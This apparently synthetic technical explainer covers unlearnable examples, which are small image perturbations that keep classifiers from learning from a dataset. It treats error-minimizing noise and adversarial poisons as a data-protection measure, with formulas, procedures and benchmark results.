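# Unlearnable examples: small perturbations that stop a dataset from training a useful model

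## What unlearnable examples are and how their success is measured

An unlearnable example is a training example, most often an image, altered so that a neural network trained on many like it does badly on ordinary images. The alteration is too slight for people to notice. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and set a demanding goal. A network trained on the altered images should do no better than random guessing on normal test images, and the altered images should still be good enough for their owner to use as a profile picture.

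Suppose someone posts portraits of herself on a public site for people to look at, but doesn't want a company to collect them and train a classifier on them, such as a face recognizer. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to protect images in advance, points out that lawsuits and regulation respond to misuse after it has happened. She can, however, alter each file before she uploads it, and one option is to turn it into an unlearnable example.

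### The data owner and the trainer

She is the data owner, who perturbs the data before release, and the company is the trainer. Huang and colleagues assume that the data owner has full access to her own portion of the data but cannot see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or change an image once she has released it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, consider a larger owner, such as a social media company that alters all its users' pictures before showing them. This owner can perturb the whole training set but does not know the trainer's network architecture, starting weights or training routine. Both kinds of owner have to compute the perturbations on a surrogate network of their own and hope that they also work on the trainer's network.

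The trainer acts after the owner and has more freedom, including which network and training recipe to use and whether to resize, re-encode or filter the images first. Zhang and colleagues stress that the owner cannot change the perturbation after release, so success against a trainer who takes no countermeasures is weak evidence of success against one who does. Many experiments also make the trainer's task harder than it would be in practice by starting the network from random weights. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), a real unauthorized trainer typically starts from a network already trained on other data.

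Papers on unlearnable examples use conflicting names for the same roles. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender". Fowl and colleagues call the owner the "poisoner" or "attacker", and the trainer the "victim". Zhang and colleagues call the owner the "protector" and the trainer the "adversary". *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes methods that perturb data as defenses and methods that make the data learnable again as attacks. An "attack" can therefore mean either making data unlearnable or reversing that, so it is safest to check who is changing the data, and when.

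### Availability attacks, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Making unlearnable examples is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model does. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) classify such attacks by the damage they do and by whether they target particular inputs or are indiscriminate. An availability attack disrupts the system's normal operation, for example by raising its error rate. An integrity attack lets something malicious through while the system otherwise works as usual. Unlearnable examples are indiscriminate availability attacks because the data owner wants the model to have low accuracy on ordinary inputs in general. Later papers mostly use "availability attack" in this sense.

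Targeted poisoning has the narrower goal of making a trained model misclassify one chosen image. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this by adding harmless-looking, correctly labeled images to the training set, and succeeded more than half the time after poisoning only 1% of it. This would not help the woman with the portraits, since the model would still be useful for everything else.

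A backdoor doesn't protect her data either, for a similar reason. The attacker plants a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and the trained model malfunctions only when the trigger appears in its input. Accuracy on clean data stays high, which is why Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors as a way to protect data. Machine unlearning has a similar name but is a different subject. It removes the influence of particular data from a model after training.

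### How large a change the owner may make

Write a training example as a pair (x, y), where x is the image as a list of pixel values and y is its label. The data owner releases (x + δ, y). The perturbation δ has the same size as the image, and the label stays true. To keep δ hard to see, most papers limit its ℓ∞ norm, which is simply the largest absolute value among its entries:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

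An ordinary digital image stores the red, green and blue value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under this bound, each value can change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 stays between 92 and 108. The owner can change every value in the image, and a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

The 8/255 bound comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make an already trained network err. Huang and colleagues cite that research to support the claim that people cannot see such noise. Fowl and colleagues are a little more guarded, calling noise within half that bound, 4/255, "almost imperceptible" on high-resolution photographs. The 8/255 bound is best treated as a convention that makes papers comparable, not as a guarantee that a given person would miss the noise in a given portrait.

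### The two-level objective

What the data owner would like to solve is an optimization problem with a second optimization problem inside it. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

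F is the network, θ its weights, 𝓛 the loss (a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse) and 𝒟 the distribution of clean images. The lower line describes the trainer, who finds the weights θ(δ) that best fit the perturbed images. The upper line describes the data owner, who chooses the perturbations so that those weights do as badly as possible on clean images.

The difficulty is that δ does not appear in the upper loss except through θ(δ). To improve a perturbation by following a gradient, the owner has to know how the finished weights would shift if one pixel of one training image changed:

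$$\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta(\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}.$$

The last factor is easy to compute, since every training step computes a gradient of that kind, but the derivative of the finished weights is hard to compute because those weights result from thousands of training steps.

For simple models, the effect of changing a training point can be calculated directly. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier whose optimal solution satisfies a known set of equations. By differentiating those equations, they could predict how the solution responds to a small move of one training point. They added a single crafted, wrongly labeled point to 100 handwritten digits, and in their example runs the error in telling two digits apart rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. This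 approach breaks down for deep networks because training rarely reaches an exact optimum and the calculation involves a matrix with p² entries for p weights. For the network of some 450,000 weights that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, that would mean about 200 billion entries. They instead ran gradient descent backwards, recomputing earlier weights rather than storing them. This procedure worked, but ten poisoned digits in a training set of 1,000 raised the deep network's error only slightly, with no significant effect. An attack of the same size on logistic regression, a much simpler model, raised its error from 2% to 4.3%.

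Around 2019, researchers began making a small change to every training image and leaving the labels alone, instead of adding a few mislabeled points. An intruder would be unlikely to have that much access to a dataset, but someone about to publish one does. *TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) addresses abusive data collection by internet services, using changes meant to make the network's gradients vanish so that training stalls. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) considers an organization that releases data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. Its method, DeepConfuse, trains a second network to generate the noise. A classifier first trains on noisy images while the program records its weights at each step. The program then returns to each recorded set of weights, takes one trial training step on the noisy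 image, and adjusts the noise generator so that this step makes the classifier worse on the clean image. This one-step lookahead is used in place of the derivative of the whole training run. The method still required a lot of computation, which Fowl and colleagues put at five to seven days of GPU time for simple datasets.

Fowl and colleagues call a direct solution intractable for neural networks, since a single step on δ would require unrolling the entire training run and differentiating back through it. That was fair in 2021 but now needs some qualification. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) confirm that the naive calculation would fill terabytes of storage even for small handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few snapshots of training and reruns the steps between them as needed. With a branching factor of 10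 and 10,000 training steps, one exact gradient takes about as much computation as five training runs. The exact gradients of standard training were often infinite or useless, so the researchers redesigned the training routine to make them informative. They then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. These figures are for a different poisoning problem, the statistician Peter Huber's model of contaminated data, so they cannot be compared with results for small changes to every image. A data owner who does not know how the model will be trained also cannot be sure of differentiating through the right procedure.

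Practical methods therefore replace the two-level objective with an easier one. Error-minimizing noise lowers the training loss of a surrogate network trained alongside it, while adversarial poisons raise the loss of an already trained network. The owner computes both kinds of perturbation with the same tool.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, changes an image in small steps while a network's weights stay fixed. One step reads

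$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x'_t \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(F(x'_t;\theta),y)\big)\Big),$$

with a minus sign to lower the loss and a plus sign to raise it. In detail:

1. Start from the original image, x′₀ = x. Some versions start from a random point within the bound.
2. Run the current image through the surrogate network and compute the loss on the chosen label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values. It shows, for each value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
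4. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by the same step α, up or down.
5. Project: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the operation Π. Values must also stay within the valid range of 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. The perturbation is the final image minus the original.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the step is 2 levels and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. After four rounds the value is 108. The fifth round raises it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108 because each pixel value can change by at most 8 levels. Using only the gradient's sign makes sense here because this limit applies to each value separately, so a value with a small gradient can change by the full 8 levels without reducing how far the others can change.

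Each round takes one forward and one backward pass through a single network, so even the 250 rounds that Fowl and colleagues use need much less compute than a training run. But PGD controls only the surrogate network's loss on the perturbed image. The data owner cares about the loss of somebody else's network on clean images, and only experiments can show how the two losses are related.

### Clean test accuracy and the benchmark datasets

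To test that link, researchers train a new network on the perturbed images and measure its clean test accuracy, which is the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means the perturbation worked better.

Researchers usually test unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, reaches about 95% after training on the clean images, so most results on CIFAR-10 fall between 10% and 95%. Accuracy can also fall below 10%, which means that the network makes systematic mistakes. Both figures are different for the other common image datasets.

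| Dataset | Classes | Random guessing | ResNet-18 after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 10 | 10% | 96.0% (Huang and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 94.8% (Huang and colleagues); 94.6% (Fowl and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 71.0% (Huang and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 100 | 1% | 60.4% or 76.5% (Huang and colleagues) |
| ImageNet (over a million photographs) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 66.6% (Fowl and colleagues) |

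The two figures for the ImageNet subset show why a low accuracy means little without its own baseline. Huang and colleagues got the lower figure in experiments that used only a fifth of the subset's images, where clean accuracy was already 16 points lower.

The size of the accuracy drop also depends on the network. Feng and colleagues trained a small network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, and DeepConfuse lowered its clean test accuracy from 77.28% to 28.77% at a bound of 0.032, slightly above 8/255. When Fowl and colleagues tested DeepConfuse on ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 94.56% to 31.10%. The final accuracies are close, but the first network lost 49 points and the second lost 63. Fowl and colleagues also tested random noise within the 8/255 bound as a control. Accuracy stayed at 90.52%, so a perturbation of this size does little harm unless its direction is chosen carefully.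 TensorClog reduced accuracy to 84.24%, not much lower than random noise did.

Accuracy on the training images cannot replace accuracy on clean test images. Feng and colleagues saw a wide gap between the two, and when they fed their networks the noise alone, the networks still predicted the right label in 73% to 95% of cases across three datasets. A trainer who sets aside some of the released images for validation may therefore see good results and miss the problem, because those images carry the noise too. Only unperturbed images reveal it. If the training set also contains unperturbed images, the network's clean test accuracy needs to be compared with that of a network trained on those images alone.

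## Making error-minimizing noise

An ordinary adversarial example raises a network's loss. Huang and colleagues instead looked for small changes to images that lower it. Training adjusts a network's weights only in response to the loss, so an image that already has almost no loss should contribute almost nothing to training. They called such a change error-minimizing noise and said it leaves the model with "nothing" to learn. The noise does keep networks from learning to classify clean images, but this explanation is only partly right.

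### The min-min objective

The method lowers one loss in two ways, by changing the surrogate network's weights θ and by changing the noise δ on each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big].$$

With the surrogate's weights fixed, the inner minimization finds the permitted noise for each image that most lowers the loss on the true label. The outer minimization trains the surrogate as usual, but on the perturbed images. Adversarial training has the same outer minimization, but its inner step maximizes the loss to make the task harder.

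Huang and colleagues call this a bi-level (two-level) problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, object that in practice it is a min-min problem, which the method solves by alternating between the two variables. The distinction matters because the owner and the trainer have opposing goals in the data owner's real objective, whereas both parts of the min-min objective lower the same loss, and neither includes clean test images.

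Some solutions to the objective are useless to the owner. If the surrogate classifies every clean training image correctly and with high confidence, the loss is close to zero without any noise, and the images are as learnable as before. Whether the owner gets useful noise therefore depends on how far each minimization runs before switching to the other.

### The procedure

The owner starts with a surrogate network that has random weights and repeats three steps:

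1. Train the weights for M steps, each on one batch of images with their current noise.
2. Freeze the weights and go through the images. For each one, take T steps of projected gradient descent with a minus sign, starting from the current noise, and clip the result to the range from −ε to ε.
3. Measure the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed training images. If it is below λ, stop and release the images with their noise. Otherwise go back to step 1.

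The noise can be sample-wise, with a different perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by all images of a class. For class-wise noise, step 2 updates the shared perturbation using one image of the class after another, so the changes accumulate.

| Setting | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise steps per image in each pass (T) | 20 | 1 |
| Size of a noise step | ε/10 | ε/10 |
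| Stop when the error rate falls below (λ) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of the training set used to compute the noise | all of it | 20% |

Twenty steps of ε/10 can move a pixel value from one limit to the other. Class-wise noise takes only one step per image because more steps would overfit it to individual images. The number of weight steps, M, is 10 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on the ImageNet subset. With a common batch size of 128, ten steps cover 1,280 images, less than 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the noise changes before the surrogate has trained on most of the images.

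Huang and colleagues say that the noise is effective only if the weights get fewer training steps than in standard training. One reason may be that the procedure stops once the surrogate's error on perturbed images is low enough, whether the weights or the noise lowered it. A ResNet-18 can fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly without any noise, so with long weight training the procedure could stop before the noise had contributed much to lowering the error.

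Training the surrogate for long would probably also direct the noise at the wrong features. Step 2 strengthens whatever features the current surrogate uses to recognize a class. In a well-trained surrogate, many of these are real features of cats or ships, and strengthening them would not hide them from the trainer. If the surrogate has barely begun to learn, the noise itself can become the feature it uses. Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, argue that the surrogate still has to be partly trained so that the noise follows the path that a network's weights typically take during training.

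### A linear example

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the best noise exactly. The numbers below are invented for illustration and come from no paper.

Suppose a classifier separates two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, using the score w·x. The margin m = y(w·x) is positive when the classification is correct, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and starts with a margin of 0.2. The bound ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314.

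Noise δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), a sum with one term for each pixel value. Each term is largest when its noise value has size ε and the same sign as y times the weight. The best noise and the new margin are therefore

$$\delta^{*}=y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad m' = m+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i| = 0.2 + 0.0314\times 3072\times 0.01 \approx 1.16.$$

The margin has risen by about 0.96 and the loss has fallen from 0.598 to 0.272. Projected gradient descent finds the same noise, because the sign of the gradient never changes here and ten steps of ε/10 take every value to its limit. Each value has moved by only about 3% of the range, but all 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction.

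The gradient that training uses to update the weights also shrinks. For one image it is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,y\,x,$$

and the fraction in front falls from 0.45 to 0.24. The image now pulls on the weights with only about half the force, which is the "nothing to learn" argument on a small scale.

But the image itself has changed too. Putting x + δ* in place of x gives the direction in which training moves the weights:

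$$-\nabla_w\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m'}}\big(y\,x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big).$$

The term yx varies from image to image, but ε sign(w) is the same for every image in both classes, so it adds up across the dataset and pushes each weight further from zero. Training on these images makes the classifier depend more on the noise.

The formula for δ* doesn't contain x, so every image in a class gets the same noise and images in the other class get its exact opposite, even though the calculation treats each image separately. The classifier could also label the noise alone correctly, with a margin of 0.96. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, so sample-wise noise does vary within a class. The example shows only that noise computed image by image can still encode the label.

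### Accuracy by dataset and network

Huang and colleagues perturbed whole training sets with noise from a ResNet-18. They then trained that network and three other image classifiers (VGG-11, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121). Each cell below gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent, first for networks trained on clean images and then for networks trained on perturbed ones.

| Dataset | Noise | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
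|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Sample-wise | 95.38 → 35.91 | 96.02 → 8.22 | 95.97 → 7.66 | 96.37 → 10.25 |
| SVHN | Class-wise | 95.29 → 23.44 | 95.98 → 9.05 | 96.25 → 8.94 | 96.36 → 9.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sample-wise | 91.27 → 29.00 | 94.77 → 19.93 | 94.42 → 18.89 | 95.04 → 20.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-wise | 91.57 → 16.93 | 94.95 → 16.42 | 94.37 → 13.45 | 95.12 → 14.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sample-wise | 67.67 → 17.71 | 70.96 → 14.81 | 71.32 → 12.19 | 74.15 → 13.71 |
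| CIFAR-100 | Class-wise | 67.89 → 7.13 | 70.50 → 3.95 | 70.48 → 3.80 | 74.51 → 4.75 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Sample-wise | 48.66 → 11.38 | 60.42 → 12.20 | 61.58 → 11.12 | 63.76 → 15.44 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Class-wise | 71.38 → 2.30 | 76.52 → 2.70 | 79.68 → 2.70 | 80.52 → 3.28 |

On CIFAR-10, sample-wise noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 did about as badly, although the noise came from a different network, while VGG-11 still reached 29%. The stated aim was accuracy no better than random guessing, which sample-wise noise achieved only on SVHN, for every network except VGG-11. The 19.93% on CIFAR-10 is twice the guessing rate, and 14.81% on CIFAR-100 is almost fifteen times the rate there, so the networks must still have learned something that applies to clean images. Class-wise noise brought accuracy closer to guessing in most cases.

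The ImageNet results are not directly comparable with the others because Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 on those images, twice the usual bound.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, reran the published code and obtained a similar result. Their ResNet-18 reached 24.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the perturbed images, compared with 91.45% after training on clean ones. Li and colleagues also list accuracies for error-minimizing noise on four randomly initialized networks. Those figures match the class-wise CIFAR-10 results of Huang and colleagues to two decimal places, so they should not count as an independent measurement.

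### Cost

Huang and colleagues estimate that, for CIFAR-10, generating sample-wise noise takes about 60% of the computation of a standard training run, and class-wise noise about 10%. They describe noise generation overall as taking far less computation than training a model, which is accurate for class-wise noise but overstates the savings for sample-wise noise.

The 60% figure also suggests that the surrogate trains only briefly. The paper's standard CIFAR-10 run lasts 60 epochs, or passes through the training set, so 60% of it is 36 epochs. One round of sample-wise noise, with 20 steps for every image, takes roughly as much computation as 20 epochs. If the percentage refers to that standard run, the procedure stops after only about two rounds, when the surrogate has taken about 20 weight steps. So few steps could hardly bring the error on clean images below 1%, so the noise must account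 for most of the fall.

Liu and colleagues found that making error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 took 27.5 minutes. Robust error-minimizing noise, a later variant designed to withstand adversarial training, took about 15 hours. CIFAR-10 images are very small, and each noise step takes longer on photographs of ordinary size.

### Patches and mixed noise

An owner may want to add noise to only part of a picture, or several people may protect their pictures with noise they computed separately. Huang and colleagues tested both cases with class-wise noise, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. For the patch tests, they perturbed a randomly chosen square at each step of computing the noise, then placed the finished patch at a random position in each training image.

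They trained once in the standard way and once with Fast AutoAugment, which randomly alters the training images, for example by changing their contrast and sharpness, rotating them or cutting parts out. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Standard training | With Fast AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 87.23 | 90.66 |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 19.19 | 36.69 |
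| Patch of 24 × 24 pixels | 26.42 | 50.60 |
| Full image, 32 × 32 pixels | 16.42 | 22.89 |
| One of two class-wise sets, chosen at random for each image | 25.41 | 56.20 |
| Class-wise noise plus random noise | 14.94 | 30.40 |

A 16 × 16 patch, covering a quarter of the image, worked almost as well as noise over all of it, but an 8 × 8 patch, covering one sixteenth, hardly worked. The linear example suggests why size matters. In that example, the 192 values in an 8 × 8 patch could raise the margin by only 0.06, compared with 0.24 for a 16 × 16 patch and 0.96 for the full image. The example doesn't explain why a 24 × 24 patch did worse than the 16 × 16 one. Huang and colleagues suspect that augmentation more often leaves smaller patches unchanged, but the larger patch also did worse in standard training.

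Mixing two sets of noise simulates two users who each made their own, or an owner who replaces a set that has become known. Mixing raised the trained model's accuracy from 16% to 25% under standard training, and from 23% to 56% when the trainer augmented the images. Huang and colleagues call the loss of effectiveness slight, which is a fair description only of the result under standard training. Adding random noise to a class-wise set did not weaken the protection under standard training, but did under augmentation.

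### Does the network find nothing to learn?

Huang and colleagues explain class-wise and sample-wise noise differently. Their formal goal is for the network to learn a strong correlation between noise and labels, and they think this happens with class-wise noise. Sample-wise noise is different for every image, so they see no explicit correlation with the label. They say the model can ignore these images because their error is low.

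However, the error is low only for the surrogate at the end of the procedure, and the trainer starts from different weights. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about 2.3. The noise was not computed for those weights, so the perturbed images have a high loss at the start of training and do change the network's weights.

Liu and colleagues measured how the noise changes the direction in which images push a network's weights. For each batch, they compared the gradient from clean images with the gradient from the same images with noise, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. With random starting weights the similarity was 0.65, so both versions pushed the network in broadly the same direction. After one epoch of training on the perturbed images it was −0.12, after the third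 it was 0.23, and after the tenth it was close to zero. The network had evidently learned something in the first epoch that changed how it responded to these images.

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether networks had learned the noise. They took perturbations from the training set, added them to randomly chosen other images, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label associated with the noise. Networks trained on error-minimizing noise were relatively accurate on this test, whether the noise was added to training images or test images. This accuracy shows that the networks had not ignored the perturbed images during training.

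Huang and colleagues had also seen a network follow class-wise noise even when the picture contradicted it, in a test of whether the noise could serve as a backdoor trigger. They added the noise of a wrong class to clean test images and counted how often the network predicted that class. It did so about 75% of the time when at least 80% of the training images carried error-minimizing noise. Adversarial noise reached that rate with only 20% of the training images perturbed, and they used this comparison to argue that their method differs from a backdoor attack.

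Some evidence does support the "nothing to learn" explanation. Li and colleagues added up how far the weights of a ResNet-18 moved from epoch to epoch. When the network started from random weights, they moved much less on images with error-minimizing noise than on clean ones. The findings are consistent if the network first learns to read the label from the noise, which is easy and quickly lowers the loss. After that, little loss is left to make it learn what cats and ships look like. "Nothing to learn" would then reasonably describe the later part of training, but not the beginning.

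On this account, protection depends on the noise being easier to learn than the image itself, and that can change with the network's initial weights. When Li and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, training on the perturbed images changed its weights about as much as training on clean ones, and its accuracy on clean test images rose along with its training accuracy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearnable examples in general make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They test this by changing each test image with a single signed gradient step that raises the loss, then measuring how much accuracy falls, since such a step works best on a nearly linear model. They compared networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images with networks trained on clean images alone. With error-minimizing noise, a step of 1/255 reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points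 more in the networks trained on the mixed images. This supports their idea only indirectly, because a network can be sensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Later changes to the procedure

Researchers have since replaced almost every part of the procedure. The noise step does not need projected gradient descent, as Huang and colleagues themselves showed. In one variant they dropped the fixed bound and instead added a penalty on the size of the noise:

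$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y),\qquad c=1.$$

They ran 200 noise steps after every 100 weight steps. The resulting noise was still very effective, though slightly less so than the original.

Other methods keep the alternation but change the objective of the noise step. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) trains the surrogate on the perturbed images as before, but its noise step lowers the mutual information between the features of the clean and perturbed images (how much one set of features reveals about the other). This aims directly to make what a network learns from the perturbed images different from what it would need for clean ones. Robust error-minimizing noise and stable error-minimizing noise are instead designed to work even if the trainer uses adversarial training.

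Meerza and colleagues add the noise to an encoded version of the image instead of its pixels. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. They perturb the 512 numbers that describe the image's overall content, rebuild the image, and compute the surrogate's loss on the result. They update the surrogate after ten noise steps and stop once training accuracy is above 99%, the same threshold as for sample-wise noise in the original method. The changes look like shifts in lighting or tone instead of grain. The bound applies to the code and does not limit how far any pixel value can move, so results with this method are not comparable with results under the 8/255 pixel bound.

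Some researchers have gone back to a genuine two-level problem. In BAIT, the method of Li and colleagues, the owner copies the surrogate, gives the copy one training step on perturbed images with their true labels, and then adjusts the noise according to how the updated copy responds. BAIT also sets a harder objective, since the noise for "ship" must make the surrogate label a photograph of another class, such as a cat, as a ship. This objective strengthens the link between noise and label more directly than error-minimizing noise does. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on the resulting images reached 10.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to guessing, against 16.42% for class-wise error-minimizing noise. BAIT computed its noise on a surrogate already trained on ImageNet, so the difference may not be due to the new objective alone.

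*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) makes the owner's real goal, poor performance on clean validation images, the upper level of the optimization problem. It follows the formulation of GUE, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, models the owner and the trainer as players in a game. The loss on clean images has no upper limit, so maximizing it can make the gradients explode. The method instead minimizes the loss on all the wrong labels. A second network generates the noise, as in DeepConfuse.

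Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure instead. Their method, PIL, first trains a linear classifier on the clean images for 30 iterations, then leaves it fixed and updates the noise for 30 steps. With W for the classifier's weights, the noise minimizes

$$0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\delta W,\,y)+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((x-\delta)W,\ \text{uniform}\big).$$

The first term makes the label predictable from the noise alone. The second makes the linear classifier rate every class as equally likely once that noise is subtracted from the image. The owner releases x − δ, so a network trained on the released images learns to link the subtracted noise with the label.

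Computing this noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, about a fortieth of the time needed for error-minimizing noise. ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data reached 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.11% on CIFAR-100. Making unlearnable examples evidently doesn't require a deep surrogate or alternating updates to weights and noise, as long as the noise encodes the label in a form that is easy to learn.

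The evidence for all these methods is experimental. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for offering no formal guarantee and for working only when every training image is perturbed. Its method replaces the surrogate's loss with an estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the data, and computes noise that provably raises it. The Bayes error does not depend on which features a particular network learns first.

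## Using adversarial examples as poisons

Error-minimizing noise makes an image easier for a surrogate network to classify. Fowl and colleagues instead made each image as hard as possible for a trained network to classify, then released it with its true label. These images are ordinary adversarial examples, but they act as poisons in a training set. Huang and colleagues had tried much the same thing earlier that year and reported that it did not work.

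### The procedure and its two objectives

The owner trains a surrogate on clean images in the usual way, for 40 epochs in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and then freezes its weights θ*. For each image, the owner runs 250 steps of projected gradient descent with a plus sign, which raises the surrogate's loss on the true label:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

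The owner releases the perturbed image with the label yᵢ. This version is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. The class-targeted version fixes the wrong class in advance with a permutation g of the labels that leaves no label in its place:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

Fowl and colleagues used g(i) = i + 3, wrapping around after the last class. In CIFAR-10's numbering, this pushes every cat image towards "frog" and every frog image towards "truck", while the images keep their original labels.

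The surrogate's weights stay fixed in both objectives, so the owner can perturb each image separately. This suits a company that receives new pictures every day. Fowl and colleagues point out that error-minimizing noise, by contrast, needs the whole training set at once. However, their method requires a network already trained on suitable clean data, which they list as a limitation. Training the surrogate and perturbing CIFAR-10 typically took them about six hours on four graphics processors. They estimate that using a ready-made surrogate and running the attack once per image, instead of several times, would cut this time to about an eighth.

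In the linear example given for error-minimizing noise, reversing the sign of the noise lowers the margin from 0.2 to about −0.76, and the loss rises from 0.598 to 1.146. The image also pulls harder on the weights, since the fraction in front of the gradient grows from 0.45 to 0.68. Training now moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_w\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m'}}\big(y\,x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big).$$

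The term −ε sign(w) is the same for every image and pushes each weight towards the opposite sign from the surrogate's. A classifier with the surrogate's weights negated would classify the perturbed image correctly, with a margin of 0.76, but misclassify the clean one.

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) argue for adversarial training as a countermeasure. As part of that argument, they compare noise that moves features towards the true label with noise that moves them away, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, one strong feature that averages y, and d weak features that average ηy, where η is small. All the features vary randomly around these averages with standard deviation σ. The data's owner can move each weak feature by 2η, which changes its average to 3ηy if the move is towards the label and to −ηy if it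 is away. Tao and colleagues prove that both changes make the best classifier for the perturbed data worse on clean data, and that moving features away from the label always does more harm.

For reversed features, the accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the values that Tao and colleagues use as an illustration, 10,000 weak features give an accuracy of 50%, compared with 92% after training on clean data. With 30,000 weak features, accuracy falls to 16%, because the classifier now relies mostly on features it has learned the wrong way round.

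The same calculation for strengthened features gives 90% and 97%, so error-minimizing noise has little effect in the model. It does far more damage to real networks, probably because noise from a barely trained surrogate can add new features, while noise in the model can only strengthen features that already point to the right class. The model therefore helps explain why adversarial poisons can push accuracy below random guessing, but it doesn't reliably predict which method works better on photographs.

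### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on fully perturbed training sets. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Perturbation bound | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, class-targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, class-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 94.56 | 94.56 | 66.56 | 66.56 |
| 4/255 | 40.14 | 23.79 | 45.07 | 3.57 |
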